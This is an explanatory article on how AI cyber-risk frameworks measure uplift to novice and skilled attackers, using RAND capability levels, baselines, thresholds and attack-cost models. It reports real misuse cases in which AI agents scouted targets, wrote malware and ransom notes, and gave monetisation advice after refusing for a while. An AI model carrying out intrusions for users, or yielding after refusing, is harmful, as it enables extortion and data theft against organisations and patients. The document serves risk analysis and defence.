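# Novice Uplift and Skilled-Attacker Uplift in Definitions of AI Cyber Risk

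## Attackers, uplift and capability thresholds

Novice uplift and skilled-attacker uplift are two measures of how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model adds to the danger of cyberattacks. "Uplift" is the extra ability the model gives a person or group, compared with what they could do using other available tools. Novice uplift applies to would-be attackers with little or no hacking training. Skilled-attacker uplift applies to those who could run intrusions without the model, from professional criminals to government hacking units.

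The distinction between novice uplift and skilled-attacker uplift matters because AI developers and governments now write definitions of dangerous cyber capability and tie consequences to them, such as a delayed release or a shorter list of customers. The writers of each definition must decide whose attacks to worry about, and some don't state their choice. The models at issue are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write software, and an "agent", meaning a model with access to a computer, also runs it, reads the result and tries again.

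### The stages of an attack

The defence company Lockheed Martin divides a break-in to an organisation into seven stages, which security specialists call the cyberattack chain or kill chain. For example, a criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital starts with reconnaissance, finding out what software the hospital runs and who works in its accounts office. In weaponization he prepares a malicious program. Delivery gets the program to the hospital, perhaps as an email attachment. In exploitation the program takes advantage of a software flaw or a careless click and starts to run. Installation gives it lasting access to the hospital's systems. Through command and control the criminal sends it instructions from outside. In the last stage, actions on objectives, he copies the patient records, locks the originals and demands payment. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods,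 describes the same process in much finer detail.

These stages differ greatly in difficulty. Sending an email takes almost no effort, while finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can take an expert months. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) call the hard stages bottlenecks and argue that they have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it makes those stages easy.

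### The range of attackers

Lists of attackers usually group them by motive. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) uses the Canadian government's list: nation-states, cybercriminals, hacktivists (who attack for a political cause), terrorist groups, thrill seekers and insiders. But motive is a poor guide to skill, and the categories overlap. For example, some criminal gangs include moonlighting government hackers.

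RAND, an American research organisation, instead classifies attackers by their means. For a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, it worked with outside experts to define five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions, which are condensed in the table below.

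| Level and RAND's title | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
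| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organisation | World-renowned criminal groups; well-resourced terrorists; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
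| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND grades operations rather than groups, so one group can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of addresses is running an OC1 operation, even if he is capable of more sophisticated ones. The levels are points on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. RAND offers the level titles only as intuitive examples.

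Hobbyists sit at OC1, professionals who work alone at OC2 and the big ransomware gangs at OC3. An advanced persistent threat (APT), a well-resourced and usually state-backed group that runs long, targeted intrusions, typically works at OC4. Only a handful of state projects reach OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Its experts agreed much more closely about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5, so the top two levels are less certain.

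A complete novice falls at the bottom of OC1 or below it, since even RAND's amateur has some professional knowledge of security. Skilled attackers begin at about OC2. Hobbyists, IT staff and programmers who could manage a simple intrusion but not a harder one fall in between, and much of the argument about "novices" is about them.

RAND made the scale for the theft of AI models, so it fits other crimes only approximately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses it to model ransomware and infrastructure disruption. No accepted alternative exists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports no earlier attempt to standardise the analysis of people who might misuse AI for both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

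### Uplift and the counterfactual baseline

Uplift is a difference, so it needs something to subtract. That something is the counterfactual baseline: the tools and help an attacker is assumed to have without the model. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the sum is simple:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate at the baseline

An evaluator can do the same with hours or money. The hard part is choosing the baseline. Suppose a hobbyist tries to break into ten small firms whose servers have a flaw that researchers have already published. With a new AI model, he gets into six of them in a weekend. With only a search engine he would have got into one, so the model's uplift is five firms. If he could have bought a ready-made break-in kit on a criminal market and got into five, the uplift is one. If last year's model, which anybody can use, would have got him into four, the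 uplift is two. An evaluator can therefore report a large or trivial effect for the same model and hobbyist, depending on the baseline, even if every measurement is accurate.

The right baseline depends on the attacker. A search engine could be a fair comparison for a hobbyist, who may not know where to buy the kit or may not dare to. A professional criminal already owns the kit, so a test that gives every attacker only a search engine will overstate what the professional gains from AI.

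RAND researchers asked people to solve "capture the flag" challenges, practice hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Participants had eight hours and the help of the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift, and almost everyone failed the harder challenges. In June 2026, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, running two of Anthropic's models from early 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using plain instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge.

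Set the agent against the 2025 chatbots and the gain is enormous. Set whatever model comes next against that agent, on those same puzzles, and the gain in success rate will be zero, because nothing remains to solve. (The targets were passive systems with no defender watching, and the researchers themselves ran the agent, stepping in only when a process hung, so the result is an estimate of what a novice could do with it.)

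Developers and researchers handle the moving baseline differently. Murray and colleagues fix it at attackers who make little or no use of AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous model abilities, gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example of a baseline for deciding which kinds of risk to track. It counts a harm as "net new" if nobody could have caused it with such tools, or if the only new thing is its scale, the cost of causing it or the kind of attacker who can cause it.

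A frozen baseline captures uplift that accumulates over successive models. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before it, a dozen modest steps can make an untrained person competent without any single step looking significant. The drawback of a frozen baseline is that a model offering nothing beyond its free competitors can still count as dangerous, and its developer will ask, with some justification, what holding it back would achieve.

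### Doing new things and doing more

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets attackers do something they could not do before, as when an office worker with no training breaks into a server. Throughput uplift lets attackers do what they already can, but faster or more often, as when a ransomware gang goes from five victims a month to fifteen.

Capability uplift often goes to novices and throughput uplift to professionals, since someone who can't carry out an attack has nothing to speed up. But a professional criminal gang that never had the talent to find zero-days gains a new capability if a model finds them, and an amateur fraudster who already sends fifty bad phishing emails a day gains throughput if a model sends five thousand.

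A large enough increase in throughput can also give attackers a new capability, even if they already knew how to carry out each step. An OC4 operation takes 100 people working for a year. If a model let each member of a ten-person gang do the work of ten people, the gang would have enough labour for such an operation. It would still lack the legal cover and the access to communications networks that a state provides.

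Murray and colleagues show where each kind of help enters the damage. They build their risk models from four quantities, which in the simplest case multiply:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, a thousand amateurs who each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cost each victim $50,000 do $10 million of damage a year. Twenty criminal crews who each make ten attempts a year, succeed 10 per cent of the time and cost each victim $2 million do $40 million. A model that brings in another two thousand equally able amateurs adds $20 million, while one that lets the crews double their attempts adds $40 million. With different figures, the amateurs could add more damage than the crews. The real figures are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues rely on expert estimates,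 and their experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts.

Their terms for uplift are a little finer. Volume uplift is a rise in the number of attacks, which is the same as throughput. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims, which is close to capability uplift. Efficacy uplift is a rise in the chance of success, and it can be of either sort, since going from 10 to 12 per cent improves an existing ability while going from zero to 10 per cent creates a new one.

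### Frameworks, thresholds and severe harm

Frontier models are the most advanced of their time, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities trigger extra safeguards. Such an ability is called a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member firms have published a framework and name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

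Developers could use other kinds of threshold instead. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or size of the harm, which is what people care about but nobody can yet estimate reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model helps to cause a specific disaster. The Forum finds that capability thresholds are the most common choice for cyber risk, as a compromise between what is measurable and what is relevant. Murray and colleagues think this compromise is weak, because a developer that never measures risk cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

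OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, and each requires safeguards. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops such a model and safeguards against misuse before release. If the model reaches High in cyber abilities, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving before using it at large scale inside the company. A model at the Critical level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, and the 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

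These levels affect real products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. It released that model at first only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

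Frameworks are still company policy, so companies can change them. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Governments have also begun to take an interest in what the frameworks contain. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that explains how its practices line up with a California law on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

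The thresholds depend on how much damage counts as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the bar high on purpose and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. An ordinary ransomware attack falls far short of this standard, even if it ruins a firm. The definition sets a total but not the number of attacks that may add up to it, so $200 billion in damage could come from one catastrophe or from a hundred thousand thefts of $2 million each. The Frontier Model Forum lists among its open questions whether to worry about uplift spread across many novices or uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack.

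### Two definitions and one model

Suppose that two developers each write a one-line definition, both invented here.

- **Definition A:** A model is dangerous if it enables a person with no hacking training to break into a company's network.
- **Definition B:** A model is dangerous if it enables an expert team to break into well-defended networks twice as often as before.

Now suppose that both developers train the same model. Given the address of an unpatched server, it picks the right published attack program, installs it, corrects the errors and tells the user what to type next. It cannot find new flaws or break into a network whose owners keep their software current. A nineteen-year-old who could not have broken into anything a month earlier uses it to enter the network of a small accounting firm. The expert team tries it for an afternoon and goes back to its own scripts, which do the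 same job faster.

A developer using Definition A must withhold the model until it has safeguards in place, while one using Definition B can release it online for anyone to download without breaking its own rules.

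## Uplift to unskilled attackers

The nineteen-year-old at the accounting firm gained an ability he did not have a month earlier. In the strict sense, novice uplift is this kind of gain, in which an untrained person goes from near-certain failure at the baseline to a realistic chance of success at a particular attack. Applying this definition requires deciding who counts as a novice, which attack to test and how large the improvement must be.

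### Novices, new abilities and the size of the help

Developers describe the novice differently. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled" attacker and in places a "low-to-medium skilled" one. Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled" attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, which collected these definitions, uses the label "non-expert uplift", which could cover both a person who has never typed a command and a student who has passed a course in network security.

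A beginner and a student can get very different results from the same model. If a chatbot gives sound advice but cannot act, the student can follow the advice, but the beginner may not recognise an error message. An agent reads the error messages itself, so the beginner gains more from it than the student, who could have done part of the work anyway. RAND's results with the chatbots of 2025 and the agent of early 2026 fit this explanation.

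Whether a model gives someone a new ability depends on the attack as well as the person. Amazon sets its threshold at a hard task, discovering and exploiting new, high-value vulnerabilities. A student who can break into an unpatched server only with a model's help has gained a new ability, but one far below that threshold.

Nobody has agreed on how large the uplift must be. The Forum notes that developers ask for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and then rely on their own judgement. The unit of measurement also matters. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 2 per cent has multiplied it by twenty, but he still fails 98 times in 100. If he wants to attack one particular hospital, the model has hardly helped him. If a thousand such novices each try ten small firms, the expected number of break-ins rises from 10 to 200.

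### The argument in four premises

The argument that novice uplift makes a model dangerous has four premises:

1. Many people have the intent to attack but not the skill.
2. Lack of skill is what stops them, rather than lack of money, lack of access or fear of arrest.
3. AI supplies the missing skill, beyond what existing tools and services supply.
4. The attacks this opens up can reach severe harm.

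Developers tend to describe only AI's part in this risk. For example, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) states that language models can lower the barrier to attack by turning complex knowledge into plain instructions. The automated part of the evaluation consisted of security questions and forty hacking puzzles. Such tests measure what a model knows and can do, but not how many people want to use it for crime, what else stops them, or whether they could have bought the same help elsewhere.

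### Intent without skill

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. It describes a cybercrime community that since the 1990s has included many "skids", or script kiddies, who run other people's tools without understanding them. When sellers began to advertise "dark AI", meaning chatbots supposedly stripped of their safety restrictions, forum members posted many requests for free access.

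The main objection is that asking for a free hacking chatbot is weak evidence that someone wants to cause a disaster. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to the forums value company and belonging as much as knowledge. The changes AI had made to the forum economy were mostly in search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams, where people want easy money.

Opportunity can create intent. In 2026 Japanese police arrested a 15-year-old over an attack on an anime streaming service, according to NDTV's *15-Year-Old Arrested In Japan For Using ChatGPT To Delete 46,000 Anime Accounts*. He told investigators that he had nothing against the company and had chosen it because "there were many accounts I could log into". A model that makes more targets easy to attack might tempt people who would never have looked for one. One case is weak evidence, though, and the boy could already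 program. It is safe to assume that opportunity can create intent for petty crime and vandalism, but much less safe to assume this for attacks on the scale that frameworks call severe.

### Money, access and fear of arrest

Lack of money stops few would-be attackers. The ransomware kits described below sold for $400 to $1,200, and a hacker who used AI agents to break into about 100 company websites spent about $50 per attack on model fees, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). Access is not a major obstacle either, because poorly protected systems are exposed on the open internet.

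The stronger objection is that breaking in is only part of the job. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, and that dull work such as administration, managing customers and "cashing out" (turning the proceeds into money the criminal can spend) holds many criminal businesses back. A case from June 2026 supports this. OALABS, a group of security researchers, recovered more than 1,000 sessions from a server on which an attacker had run the AI agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. He had broken into at least 14 companies, but according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the logs contain no confirmation that he made money from the stolen data.

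Models can also help attackers profit from a break-in. Claude drafted a report on each successful break-in, with an estimate of what the data was worth. Help Net Security reports that both agents refused more often at this stage than at any other, but that the attacker eventually got a list of ways to profit. He may have lacked the contacts or the nerve to use it.

AI does little to reduce the risk of arrest and may increase it. The OALABS attacker's logs revealed his identity and his location in Addis Ababa, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. Bulgarian police arrested a 19-year-old in Sofia whom they accuse of using AI in attacks on state institutions, broadcasters and companies, according to BNT's *ГДБОП задържа 19-годишен за кибератаки срещу БНТ, БНР и държавни институции*.

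In defense of the premise, arrests come after the damage, and the risk of arrest did not deter either of these attackers. Beginners may not know how much evidence they leave behind. But such cases cannot show how many people the risk did deter, because those people never appear in the news. Lack of skill is therefore one obstacle among several. A model that removes it enables attacks only by people whom the remaining obstacles do not stop, probably a small share of those who would like to try.

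### Skill that was already for sale

Unskilled people could commit cybercrime long before language models existed, and Hughes and colleagues trace how this became possible. The hackers of the 1980s built their own tools. Later hackers sold theirs, but the tools were hard to use, so people also began selling help with setting them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to sell the finished service, which is known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Some groups now break into companies and sell the access, while others rent out networks of hijacked computers. In "ransomware-as-a-service", developers supply ransomware, the software that locks a victim's files, to customers who carry out the attacks. A person with enough money and the right contacts can also hire a hacker to do everything.

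The main objection to the claim that AI supplies missing skill is that novices can already buy attack kits, which raises the baseline for measuring uplift. Amazon's threshold measures uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", but it is unclear whether a kit sold on a criminal forum counts as publicly available. If it does, a model that writes ransomware for a novice may provide nothing the novice couldn't have bought for a few hundred dollars.

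The forum evidence supports the objection. Hughes and colleagues sampled nearly 98,000 discussion threads from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. Low-skilled members got little use out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Most of the people who benefited could already program, and they used AI for routine jobs such as checking for errors. A second sample ran to July 2026. By then AI coding had spread widely on the forums, but it still worked well only for skilled members.

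An AI agent can help an unskilled attacker in two ways that a ransomware kit can't. First, if a kit fails on a particular victim's network, a buyer who doesn't understand it must go back to the seller, while an agent can read the error and try something else. Second, a kit only locks files once someone has broken into the network, which takes skill or another purchase, while an agent can both break in and lock the files.

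The other reply is that someone who gets an agent to do the whole job has less reason to ask for help on forums, and so may never appear in the archive. The OALABS attacker could be one such person. Hughes and colleagues would answer that individual cases attract attention but may be experiments that never lead to harm at scale. They also point out that security companies, which publish many of these cases, have an incentive to make them sound important.

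A hired hacker is a harder baseline for an AI agent to beat, since the customer needs no skill. But the customer has to pay for each job and find a criminal who won't just keep the money, and the hacker becomes a witness. An agent costs less and is available to anyone with an account, though its developer can notice what the attacker is doing and ban him.

### New ability or more speed

Companies that supply AI models or computing services have published the most detailed accounts of low-skilled misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes two of the best-known cases. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes another, a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which protect company networks. The table lists these three cases with the OALABS and Japanese cases.

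| Case | Attacker | What the attacker could do alone | What the AI did | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller (Anthropic) | A seller in the UK, active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 | Apparently could not write encryption or fix faults | Wrote the ransomware and its means of avoiding detection | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200; no named victims |
| Data extortion (Anthropic) | One cybercriminal | Not stated; brought his own preferred methods | Looked for targets, helped to break in, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | At least 17 organisations in a month; demands from $75,000 to over $500,000; no payments mentioned |
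| FortiGate campaign (AWS) | A Russian-speaking person or small group, probably after money | Could run standard tools; could not adapt when they failed | Planned attacks, wrote tools and commands | Access to over 600 devices in more than 55 countries; stolen passwords; no ransom mentioned |
| Fourteen companies (Help Net Security) | A beginner in Addis Ababa | Very little, judging by his vague instructions | Researched targets, wrote attack code, collected data | At least 14 break-ins; no confirmed profit |
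| Anime service (NDTV) | A self-taught 15-year-old in Japan | Found the flaw and wrote the first program | Helped to rewrite the program so that it ran faster | 46,812 cancelled accounts; weeks of disruption |

According to Anthropic, the ransomware seller gained a new ability, because he went from being unable to build ransomware to selling it. His customers gained none, because they could already buy it from many other sellers. Anthropic inferred his dependence on Claude from how he used it, which is reasonable evidence but does not test what he could have done without it. The report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and relied on Claude to write the code. Claude saved him labour, and samples of his malware appeared on a public virus-scanning site within two hours of Claude producing them.

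The details of the extortion campaign suggest that AI mainly made the attacker faster, although Anthropic presents the case as a sign that AI is lowering the barrier to sophisticated crime. The attacker gave Claude Code a file of instructions describing his preferred methods, which a complete novice would not have. Anthropic's reconstruction of the file includes a checklist for every new network. Claude did make some decisions itself, such as which data to steal and how much to demand. Anthropic says that a lone operator could have the impact of a whole criminal team, and that such attacks would be harder and slower by hand. This is throughput uplift, though some of the work may have been beyond the attacker's own ability.

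AI mostly made the FortiGate attacker faster, but it also gave him some new ability. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, he got into about fifteen devices a day. He exploited no flaw in the devices, only weak passwords on systems without multi-factor authentication. A person could do that by hand, but slowly. He could not, however, have written so many tools alone. AWS would normally expect such a collection from a well-resourced development team. The tools were crude and failed outside simple conditions. AWS says his advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

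Of the five cases, the one involving fourteen companies is the best evidence of novice uplift in the strict sense. The attacker often gave only vague prompts, and Claude worked out the steps, from finding weak points to checking that the break-in had worked. Nobody knows what he would have achieved with a purchased kit, so even in this case the uplift over tools sold on the criminal market is a guess.

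In the Japanese case, ChatGPT only helped the boy make his program faster. He wrote the program to cancel accounts, found that it ran slowly, and finished it in another programming language with ChatGPT's help. The damage was still the easiest of the five cases to verify, because the company had to repair its systems and ask customers to register again.

Other accounts from 2026 leave the attacker's own skill unclear. Reports on the Sofia arrest and the $50 break-ins do not establish what the accused could do unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who judged that a Chinese-speaking individual gained mainly speed and scale from using a DeepSeek model against systems in Asia. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a state spy, a hacktivist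 and several people out for money, who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators.

Anthropic adds that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This makes the question of new ability harder to settle. Investigators used to infer an attacker's skill from the attack itself, but if an agent carried it out, they need to see the attacker's instructions. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that attackers left behind on computers running AI coding tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports from the same research that hackers of all skill levels use mostly closed models, which only the developer can run. But these logs came to light because their owners were careless, so they probably leave out careful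 professionals and could easily make AI-assisted crime look more amateurish than it is.

### From small break-ins to severe harm

None of these cases comes close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The usual explanation is that novices start with so little skill that even a large gain leaves them weak. The FortiGate attacker, for example, moved on when he met patched software or closed ports, and he admitted in his notes on one victim that its key systems were "well-protected". The attacks that the Frontier Model Forum suggests as precedents for worst-case planning were the work of skilled people. A computer science graduate student wrote the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and the American and British governments blame the Russian military for NotPetya, which wrecked company networks around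 the world in 2017.

Novices could do severe harm together, but it would probably take a great many of them. If each of the fourteen companies had lost $2 million, an invented figure, their attacker would have caused $28 million of damage, and reaching $200 billion would take about 7,000 attackers like him. Hughes and colleagues expect that if automation spread, ransomware gangs and the owners of hijacked networks would soon compete for the same machines and customers. Companies would presumably also fix the weaknesses that thousands of people were exploiting. Both effects would make total damage rise more slowly than the number of attackers.

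Another answer is that a badly defended target can still be an important one. The organisations in the extortion campaign included healthcare providers and emergency services. An attacker who can only breach badly defended systems could still kill people if one of those systems belongs to a hospital. But thousands of deaths would require attacks on many such targets at once or on an unusually critical one, and operators of the most critical systems have more reason to defend them.

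The most serious reply is that novices' low starting skill may stop mattering. When a model only gives advice, the user's lack of skill limits what he can do with it, but when an agent does the work, the limit is the agent's ability. If a future agent could break into hardened targets from a one-line request, a beginner could launch an attack that previously only expert teams could. He would still be worse than they are at choosing a victim, hiding his tracks and collecting the money, but someone who only wants to destroy something doesn't need to hide his tracks or collect money.

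The FortiGate attacker's agents were well short of that in early 2026, and he could not make up the difference himself. An expert with the same tools could have fixed the failed commands and continued into the networks he abandoned.

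## Uplift to skilled and state-backed attackers

Ransomware gangs and intelligence agencies already break into networks without AI. A test that measures uplift by whether people go from failure to success will often show none for these groups, even if a model greatly increases the damage they can do. A model can help skilled attackers finish an operation sooner, run more operations at once, or do something their own experts could not.

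### Speed, number and new abilities

Speed within one operation matters most when the attacker is racing someone, such as a software company about to publish a fix or security staff who will eventually notice the intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, too fast for a security team that reads its alerts the next morning. Anthropic does not estimate how long the same people would have taken without Claude, so readers can't tell how much of that speed was uplift.

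Agents also let attackers run more operations at once. Even an agent that works no faster than a person lets one operator attack several victims, because it keeps working while he attends to something else. The group can use that capacity to attack more victims of the usual kind, or smaller ones that did not justify a week of an expert's time.

The third gain is expertise that the group lacks. A team of good intruders may have nobody who can find zero-days. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, which it calls GTG-10007, whose AI agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Some of the possible zero-days may not be real, although the group confirmed several flaws in another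 product in its own lab. Finding a dozen in a month without AI would normally take a large and unusually talented team.

A model can help skilled attackers work faster or carry out more attacks, which are both throughput uplift, or do something they could not do before, which is capability uplift. A definition based on novices misses throughput uplift. If a model halves an expert's working time but only experts can understand its output, novices cannot use it and the developer will record no danger. The definition catches capability uplift only if the model can do the whole job, such as finding a flaw and carrying out the attack from a one-line request, because a novice could then use it too. It misses a model that supplies one missing piece to a team that can do the rest.

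### Pricing an attack stage by stage

A single measure can cover all three gains if it is based on the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues propose such a measure in their Google DeepMind paper and compare it to the way economists measure inflation. Just as statisticians follow the price of a basket of household goods, the paper's "basket of cyber goods" would track how much typical attacks cost as AI models improve.

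The method has four steps:

1. **Choose the basket.** The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Google's records of real break-ins, and settled on seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. **Find the costly stages.** They split each attack into the seven stages of the attack chain and looked for those that take the most time, skill or money.
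3. **Test models on those stages.** Each test should show whether AI makes the stage quicker, more reliable, easier to repeat or possible with less skill.
4. **Combine the results** into a score for how far a model lowers the cost of attacking.

In the second step, the researchers asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to consider thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage of an attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

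| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The figures for actions on objectives, in the last row, depend heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, they fall to 11 per cent and $16,500. Weaponization, the preparation of the malicious program, has the largest share with or without that case. Exploitation, a major focus of tests of AI models, accounts for less than a tenth.

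These figures are rough. At first, only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack, and the second, where there was one, commented on the case. The experts also had a full description of what had worked, which the original attackers had to discover for themselves, so the estimates probably understate the cost of finding a successful method. In addition, few criminal gangs employ people comparable to a median specialist at Google.

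The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at staying hidden, 30 per cent at writing malware, 11 per cent at gathering information and 6 per cent at exploiting flaws. It made simple typing errors in commands and got stuck repeating small variations of a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly let attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They were judging a model from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Their breakdown of the work an attack takes without AI should become outdated more slowly.

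### What partial automation can save

The cost shares limit how much an attacker can gain from automating part of an attack. Take a job that a person finishes in one unit of time. AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster. The person still spends 1 − *f* on the rest, and the AI spends *f*/*s* on its part, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

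Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, an AI that speeds up a fraction *f* of an attacker's work can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − *f*) times faster, however fast the AI is, because the human part takes as long as before.

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
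| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At 80 per cent automation, an AI a hundred times faster than a person helps the attacker only a little more than one ten times faster. Automating another tenth of the work helps much more. The formula gives modest savings when applied to the Google experts' averages, with cost used as a proxy for work. If AI did all the weaponization at no cost, the attack would become about 1.6 times cheaper. If it also did the reconnaissance at no cost, the attack would become 2.2 times cheaper. The savings become large only when the attacker uses AI at nearly every stage.

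The share *f* has to be a share of the time the work would have taken people, not a share of the tasks. Suppose an operation consists of nine tasks that take an hour each and a tenth that takes 31 hours. An AI that does the nine short tasks does 90 per cent of the tasks but only 22.5 per cent of the 40 hours of work. At best, the operation becomes about 1.3 times as fast, whereas setting *f* to 90 per cent would wrongly give a tenfold speedup.

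Counting actions is even worse, because an agent does things no person would bother to do. A human intruder might examine the 50 most promising systems on a network, while an agent examines all 5,000. The agent has performed 99 per cent of the combined checks but saved the human only the time needed for 50.

Checking the AI's work takes time too. If AI instantly does 90 per cent of a job, but a person must spend a tenth of the original time checking that the results are real, the human share rises to 20 per cent and the speed-up falls from tenfold to fivefold.

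The limit applies differently to the number of operations, because agents can work in parallel. If each operation needs a tenth of the human labour it used to, the same staff can run ten times as many, even if each one takes as many days as before. The number depends on how often the AI needs a person, and how fast the AI works hardly matters.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

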